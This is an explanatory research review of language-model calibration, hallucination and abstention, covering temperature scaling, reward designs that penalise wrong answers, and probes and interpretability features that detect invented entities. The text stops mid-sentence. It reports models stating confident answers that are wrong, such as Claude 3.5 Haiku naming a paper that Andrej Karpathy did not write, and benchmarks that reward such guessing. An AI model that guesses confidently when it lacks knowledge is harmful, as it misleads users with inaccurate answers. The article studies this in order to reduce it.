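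Calibration also differs between companies' models on the same questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs, found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and far larger errors for other models. Opus 4.5 was only 41% accurate on the task, another example of a fairly well calibrated model being wrong most of the time.

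The confidence that very small models state may be almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under a simple prompt, assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The most extreme mismatch comes from research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Removing those that were already solved or badly stated left 87, with an average probability of 61.7%. These probabilities implied that the model would settle about 54 conjectures, but it settled 9 (10.3%). The expected calibration error was 0.513.

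The probabilities were still useful for ranking the conjectures (AUROC 0.714), which could help a mathematician decide what to try first. Among the 17 conjectures with a probability of at least 75%, the model settled 4 (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%).

This design probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence. Problems selected for their high estimated chances will include disproportionately many overestimates, even if the estimates are right on average across all problems. The probabilities also concerned whether the model would find a proof, not whether a proof it had written was correct. Khaitan and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence about planning research with this model, but weaker evidence about its confidence in ordinary answers.

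### Before and after post-training

The best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, using the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The result is dated, and it is weak evidence about calibration when a model states its confidence as a percentage or answers in free text.

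No one has published the same comparison for the leading current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in recent reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison for closed models because they would need access to the base model and its token probabilities.

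Experiments on small open models suggest that the effect depends on the kind of post-training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model became more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers.

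Post-training can restore calibration as well as damage it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gave further training to Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. Training on example answers lowered the model's average expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034 across seven benchmarks. More reinforcement learning left it at 0.135, slightly better than before, apparently because accuracy had risen toward the model's already high confidence.

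Older results for models that take images are also mixed. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning. For example, the ECE of LLaVA-13B rose from 0.101 to 0.139 on one test and fell from 0.207 to 0.096 on another.

### Correcting confidence with temperature scaling

Developers can also correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. The usual method is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested on image and text classifiers. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $T$ first, so the confidence in the top answer becomes

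$$\hat q=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ greater than 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a $T$ less than 1 raises it. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the probability of the correct answers in a separate set of labeled examples.

If the 100 questions in the earlier example each have two possible answers, $T=2.6$ lowers 90% confidence to 70% and 60% confidence to about 54%. The ECE falls from 0.16 to less than 0.02. Guo and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 16.5% to 1.3%, in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. They traced much of the overconfidence to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, even if this makes its probabilities worse on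 new examples.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an early language assistant trained on human feedback seemed badly miscalibrated, but that temperature scaling with a single value of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. The paper warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature scaling couldn't fix.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a more basic limit of temperature scaling. The method redistributes probability, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original scores don't. On questions with two options, it never changes the ranking of answers by confidence, so the curve of error against the share of questions answered stays the same.

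### What distribution shift does to calibration

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to fit $T$ came from the same distribution as the inputs the model would receive in use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. They damaged test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced some of the input categories with random ones.

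Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. The table gives the median ECE over the damaged versions, with the upper quartile in parentheses. The last column is for an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
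| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Advertisements | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Temperature scaling was better than no correction on images, though it worked less well as the damage increased, and it made results worse on advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a text classifier on 10 of 20 online discussion groups and tested it on posts from the other 10. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase the classifier's uncertainty on the unfamiliar posts, even though every answer it could give was wrong. Ensembles did better, probably because separately trained networks tend to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers their average confidence.

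The worked example shows why a correction can fail this way. The temperature of 2.6 lowers 90% to 70% because the model was right 70% of the time on familiar questions. Suppose the model also gives 90% confidence on unfamiliar questions but is right only half the time. The correction still produces 70%, which is now 20 points too high. The formula doesn't account for how familiar the input is, so it can't adjust when the relation between score and accuracy changes.

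A correction fitted on one set of images can fail to help on another, and can even raise confidence in wrong predictions. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The temperatures were below 1, so they raised confidence. On the new collection, confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings tested, while the effect on ECE was mixed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images made almost no difference on cloudy ones, where the ECE of one group of models went from 0.400 to 0.403.

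The networks in the 2019 tests were small by current standards, and later work found some improvement with scale. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Wiles and colleagues showed that larger models and larger training sets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar inputs. That is encouraging, but recent tests on language models still find the problem:

- *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling only partly corrected Mistral-7B's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.
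- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined the stated confidence of several sampled answers. The ECE was 17.6% on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5% on unfamiliar ones. Training for better calibration reduced these figures to 9.7% and 18.2%, so unfamiliar questions still had nearly twice the error.
- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted corrections on one set of questions and used them on another. One variant was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when it moved between two sets of mathematics problems. Another reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language changed.

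Some of what a model learns about its own accuracy carries over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, and their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions. The paper treats SimpleQA separately because its short factual questions differ more sharply from the training problems.

Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities with one prompt did not carry over to another, even though the questions and answers were identical. They recommend that developers set the threshold for abstaining with the prompt they will actually use.

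## How training rewards guessing, and how it can reward abstaining

A model may be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful and still guess, if neither its training nor the tests its developers care about give it any credit for abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Its expected score is

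$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$$

if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing is better at any confidence above zero. A model that guesses birthdays at random gains about one point per 365 questions, and its 364 wrong answers cost it nothing.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades chatbot replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. A guess may therefore score higher than "I don't know" even on WildBench.

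Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose data and training methods that raise the scores. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The indirect effect is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure its size. The evidence is better for reinforcement learning, in which the score itself is the training signal.

### Penalties for wrong answers

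Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention still scores 0. Answering now has an expected score of $p-L(1-p)$, which is positive only if

$$p>t=\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of $L=9$, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so a model should abstain even at 80% confidence. An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If $t=0.75$, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

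Exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an open rubric, which states the penalty in the question itself. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. A model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't in its prompt.

An open rubric can also lead a model to guess. With no rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers earn credit, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its share of right answers was then slightly higher than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. The extra attempts added about 6 percentage points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

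### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they ran four frontier models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without a consistency check. In the check, a model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

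The table shows mean scores without the check and then with it. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Score at $L=1$, no rubric | Open rubric, $L=0$ | Open rubric, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
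| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score at $L=1$ is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rates can be worked out from the first two columns. Without a rubric, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. This seems better for most purposes, but it would lower GPT-5's score by 7 points on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

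Abstaining never improves the score at $L=0$, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with a prompt that asks the model to pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from having a second try, not from abstaining. The second column shows that, under a penalty, the check improves scores even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty also has an effect without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

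At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. The models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but still answered too many questions on which their chance of being right was below the threshold. Their negative scores are a clear sign of overconfidence, because a model with accurate confidence could avoid a negative expected score by abstaining.

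One objection is that real users almost never state a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues raise it themselves and largely concede it. They grant that tests without a rubric are closer to real use and could measure whether a model judges the harm of an error from context. The closest they come to answering the objection is a comparison with students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know when they are taking an exam. By this argument, current models behave as if they were always in an exam, and an open rubric would let them tell when they are in one.

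That explains why open rubrics could make tests fairer, but it doesn't show that a model that scores well on them will abstain sensibly when a user asks a question without a rubric. The builder of a legal or medical service could include a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions sent with every question, which would partly answer this objection.

However, stating a threshold may not change much. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), when the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of trivia questions that a trained model answered fell by only 2 percentage points. Making the training reward depend on the stated threshold brought no clear improvement.

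### Rewarding abstention in training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with each other. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

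and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage.

If the reward only separates right answers from all other responses, a wrong answer and an abstention always get the same advantage, so training does not favor abstaining over answering wrongly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which applies the $L=1$ penalty during training. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

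They trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages when the models had no documents to consult:

| Model | Training reward | Right | Unanswered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right or not | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-valued | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
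| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right or not | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Three-valued | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |

The three-valued reward removed most of the wrong answers, but the trained Qwen model left more than two thirds of the questions unanswered. Compared with the same training under the ordinary reward, the three-valued reward led Llama to give about 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 43 fewer wrong ones. Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones.

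The ordinary reward almost eliminated abstention, but it doesn't always increase hallucination. When Llama could consult retrieved documents, training with the ordinary reward lowered its wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, because the model learned to answer many more questions correctly. Whether errors rise depends on how often the model abstained before training and how much its accuracy improves.

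Training on written examples is an older way to teach abstention. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the target response to "I don't know" if none of them was right, and trained a model on the result. On grade-school mathematics problems, this model abstained 91.3% of the time, although the model it started from solved 83.0% of them. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. The written examples had mostly taught the model to say "I don't know", while the reward had apparently taught it something about its own limits.

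### Why the amount of abstention is hard to control

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that a model trained with a three-valued reward can quickly learn to abstain on every question. Early in training, when a group contains both abstentions and attempts, the attempts are usually all wrong. Abstaining earns the higher reward in these groups, so it becomes more common, and the model tries fewer answers that might have been right. Once it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

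Gao and colleagues instead made the reward for abstaining depend on the answers sampled for the same question. If at least one is right, an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention gets +1. In the first stage of training, they used the ordinary reward for some of the questions so that the model would learn to answer before it learned to abstain. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, and also tested on biomedical questions from BioASQ. Each cell shows the percentages right, unanswered and wrong.

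| Training reward | NaturalQuestions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 |
| Right or not | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 |
| Fixed three-valued | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |

Gao and colleagues say their method reduces hallucination while maintaining accuracy. That is true here relative to the original model, but on NaturalQuestions the share of right answers was 13.6 percentage points higher with the ordinary reward than with their method.

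KARL outperforms the fixed reward partly because it encourages more guessing. Suppose a group has eight responses, and seven of them are attempts that are each right with probability $p$. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, abstaining on the eighth has a higher expected reward than attempting only if $(1-p)^7>p$, which holds when $p$ is below about 20%. Under the fixed reward, the threshold is 50%.

Which reward is better therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At a penalty of 1, KARL scores higher on NaturalQuestions (26.0 versus 23.4 per 100 questions) and much higher on BioASQ. At a penalty of 3, the fixed reward scores higher on NaturalQuestions (0.4 versus −7.4), but only slightly higher than a program that never answers.

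In theory, a developer could set how confident a model must be before it answers by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer gets +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right, $p$, is above $(1+r)/2$. Raising $r$ from −1 to 0 should therefore move the threshold smoothly from 0% to 50%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found a sudden jump instead. The models answered almost everything at $r=-1$ but far less at $r=-0.9$, where the threshold should be only 5%, and higher values of $r$ made little further difference.

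GRPO's formula probably explains much of this. In a group that contains only wrong answers and a share $a$ of abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is

$$\frac{(1-a)(r+1)}{(r+1)\sqrt{a(1-a)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}.$$

The reward $r$ cancels out, so as long as abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer, the size of the difference doesn't affect how strongly training favors abstaining in these groups.

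In other experiments, changing the abstention reward changed the abstention rate more gradually. When Wei and colleagues set the reward to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of unanswered questions on CRAG was 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%. They concluded that 0 was best, but their measure, right answers minus wrong ones, also scores an abstention as 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

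Several other methods from 2026 adapt the reward to each question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's confidence from its sampled answers and adjusts the reward for abstaining accordingly. It preserved accuracy but beat a fixed three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. It reduces that reward when the model abstains too often.

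### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach has the model answer every question and state its confidence, so that a user or developer can choose the threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

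$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right but whose chance of being right is easier to state accurately.

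The reward needs both parts, because with the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get a perfect score. Squaring the penalty also matters, because with the plain difference $|q-c|$, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best to claim 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that some earlier calibration rewards also fail to guarantee that honest confidence is best.

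Not every scoring rule that favors honest confidence works when added to a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score penalizes a model that states confidence $q$ by $-\ln q$ if its answer is right and by $-\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. Suppose a right answer also earns 1 point. If the model gives an answer with a 10% chance of being right and honestly reports that confidence, its expected reward is about −0.23. It would do better to write nonsense and report 0% confidence, which earns 0.

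Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
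|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the ordinary reward. Training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse only on unfamiliar datasets. On HotpotQA it reduced the ECE, but the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.69 with the Brier term).

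With this method, questions go unanswered only if someone sets a confidence threshold, and the effect of that threshold depends on how good the model's confidence estimates are. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still too high for a developer to trust the model's stated confidence. The trained model also writes more, about 249 tokens per HotpotQA question instead of 92, because it analyzes its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without this analysis it used 113 tokens, and its ECE rose only to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to do the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning.

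### Reasoning training and hallucination

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually train them with a reward for correct answers only. This training may make them hallucinate more. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% versus 47%). OpenAI attributed these results to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. We would expect the same pattern from a model that abstains less.

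These figures are weak evidence that reasoning causes hallucination, though people often cite them for it. o1 was a reasoning model too, and the three models differed in size, data and training. OpenAI said more research was needed to find the cause. Comparisons between companies also suggest that reasoning alone doesn't determine the rate. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested how well models analyzed the causes of incidents in cancer treatment. Hallucinations appeared in 61% of cases for o3 and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering, and in 32% for GPT-4o, which doesn't.

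The controlled experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues are better evidence against the usual reward. Damani and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of when models decline to answer, in which reasoning training often made models worse at abstaining.

Reasoning before answering can still help. Calderon and colleagues found that it let models recall many stored facts they otherwise missed, and OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA without a rubric, so reasoning training doesn't have to produce a model that guesses at everything.

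Newer models still differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the right answer. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses in such cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 usually does.

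## Signals inside the model

When a model guesses but should abstain, it may still contain signs that its answer is doubtful. Researchers look for these signs in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A reliable sign would let a developer warn the reader or stop the answer, even if the model expresses no doubt.

### How to read activations

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the hidden state $h$. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

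$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labeled examples, such as hidden states from right and wrong answers. If the sum $w^\top h+b$ is 2, the probe gives a probability of 88%, and if it is −2, 12%. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes $h$ anyway. The probe is too simple to compute much by itself, so when it succeeds, the information was probably already in $h$, though the model may not use it.

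A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders of this form:

$$a(x)=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(xW_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=a(x)W_{\mathrm{dec}}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes

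$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|a(x)\|_0,$$

where the second term counts the nonzero entries of $a(x)$. Because few entries are active at once, each one (a "feature") often matches something a person can name. Researchers can then test whether a feature affects the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction $d$ to the hidden state:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha d.$$

### Recognizing a name

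Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. To find a feature that responds more to unknown entities across all four types, they calculated, for each feature and type, the share of unknown entities that activated it minus the share of known ones. They then picked the feature whose smallest difference across the four types was largest. They chose a feature for known entities in the same way.

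The best features were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*. The "known" feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The labels are rough because a model can guess a fact about an entity it has no information on. They also don't separate recognition from fame, since the known entities are presumably more famous.

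Steering provides better evidence that the features matter. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, which is strong enough that it could have overloaded the model. But refusals also fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, so overloading is less likely to be the only cause. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

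The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have linked an existing recognition signal to refusal. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, copy facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was known.

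A model's recognition of an entity may sometimes depend on very few neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found single neurons that control a model's factual behavior about a particular entity. Not every entity has such a neuron, and popular entities are more likely to have one.

### How a half-familiar name leads to an invented answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* explains, replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to imitate them. Researchers can then follow how features strengthen or suppress each other on a given prompt.

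In this account, the model declines to answer by default. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them, so the model declines when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

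1. The question activates the "can't answer" features, as any question does.
2. The model recognizes Karpathy's name, which activates some of the "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's name does.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, although the model can't supply a correct title.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model continues with a plausible title. It associates Karpathy with deep learning, so it names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write.

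When the researchers suppressed the "known" features in this prompt, the model eventually declined to answer. Activating them in the question about Michael Batkin made it answer that he plays chess. These tests support the account, but the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan wasn't enough to cause a refusal, so other parts of the model must also be involved. The method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old.

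The account does explain why a subject's obscurity only partly predicts hallucination. A model can recognize a person without having the particular fact requested, and a well-known name can turn off the refusal whether or not the model has that fact. This is consistent with the finding that Llama 3 8B made more errors based on associations when the subject was popular.

### Probes as detectors

Early work on probes looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. One early paper on probes was Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Marks and Tegmark found one that carried over between different kinds of facts. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues,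 2026) reviews several such studies. Most of this early research used isolated statements or short answers, which are easier to label than the long answers people often get from chatbots.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that scores every token as the model writes. They had models write long answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each entity (a name, date or citation) as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. On text with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling system found 80.6% of the errors but flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

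The probe reads a layer near the end of the model and scores each entity by its highest-scoring token, which matters because an error is often in just one token. For example, "born in 2002" may be wrong only in the last two digits. A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. They improve detection but can change what the model writes. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the share of hallucinations the adapted probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the correct items.

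| Test | Linear probe (AUROC) | With adapters (AUROC) | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.90, more than half of a probe's warnings can be false alarms. Suppose an answer contains 60 names and dates, 6 of them invented. At the setting in the last column, the probe would flag about 4 of the 6 invented ones and about 5 of the 54 correct ones.

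Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop answers on SimpleQA whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but thresholds strict enough to reduce hallucination meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method isn't ready for practical use. The probe also isn't designed to catch false connections between real entities, such as a real paper attributed to the wrong author.

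*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes detect invented entities better than linear ones.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

A probe normally uses the whole hidden state. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked whether a few neurons would be enough. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For each neuron $j$ in the model's feedforward layers, they measured its share of the layer's output on the answer tokens,

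$$\frac{\|h^{(j)}\|}{\|h\|},$$

where $h$ is the layer's output and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from that neuron. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Less than 0.1% of the neurons remained.

The table shows the percentage of answers the classifier labeled correctly in four of the six models. The figures in parentheses are for a classifier that uses the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would score 50%.

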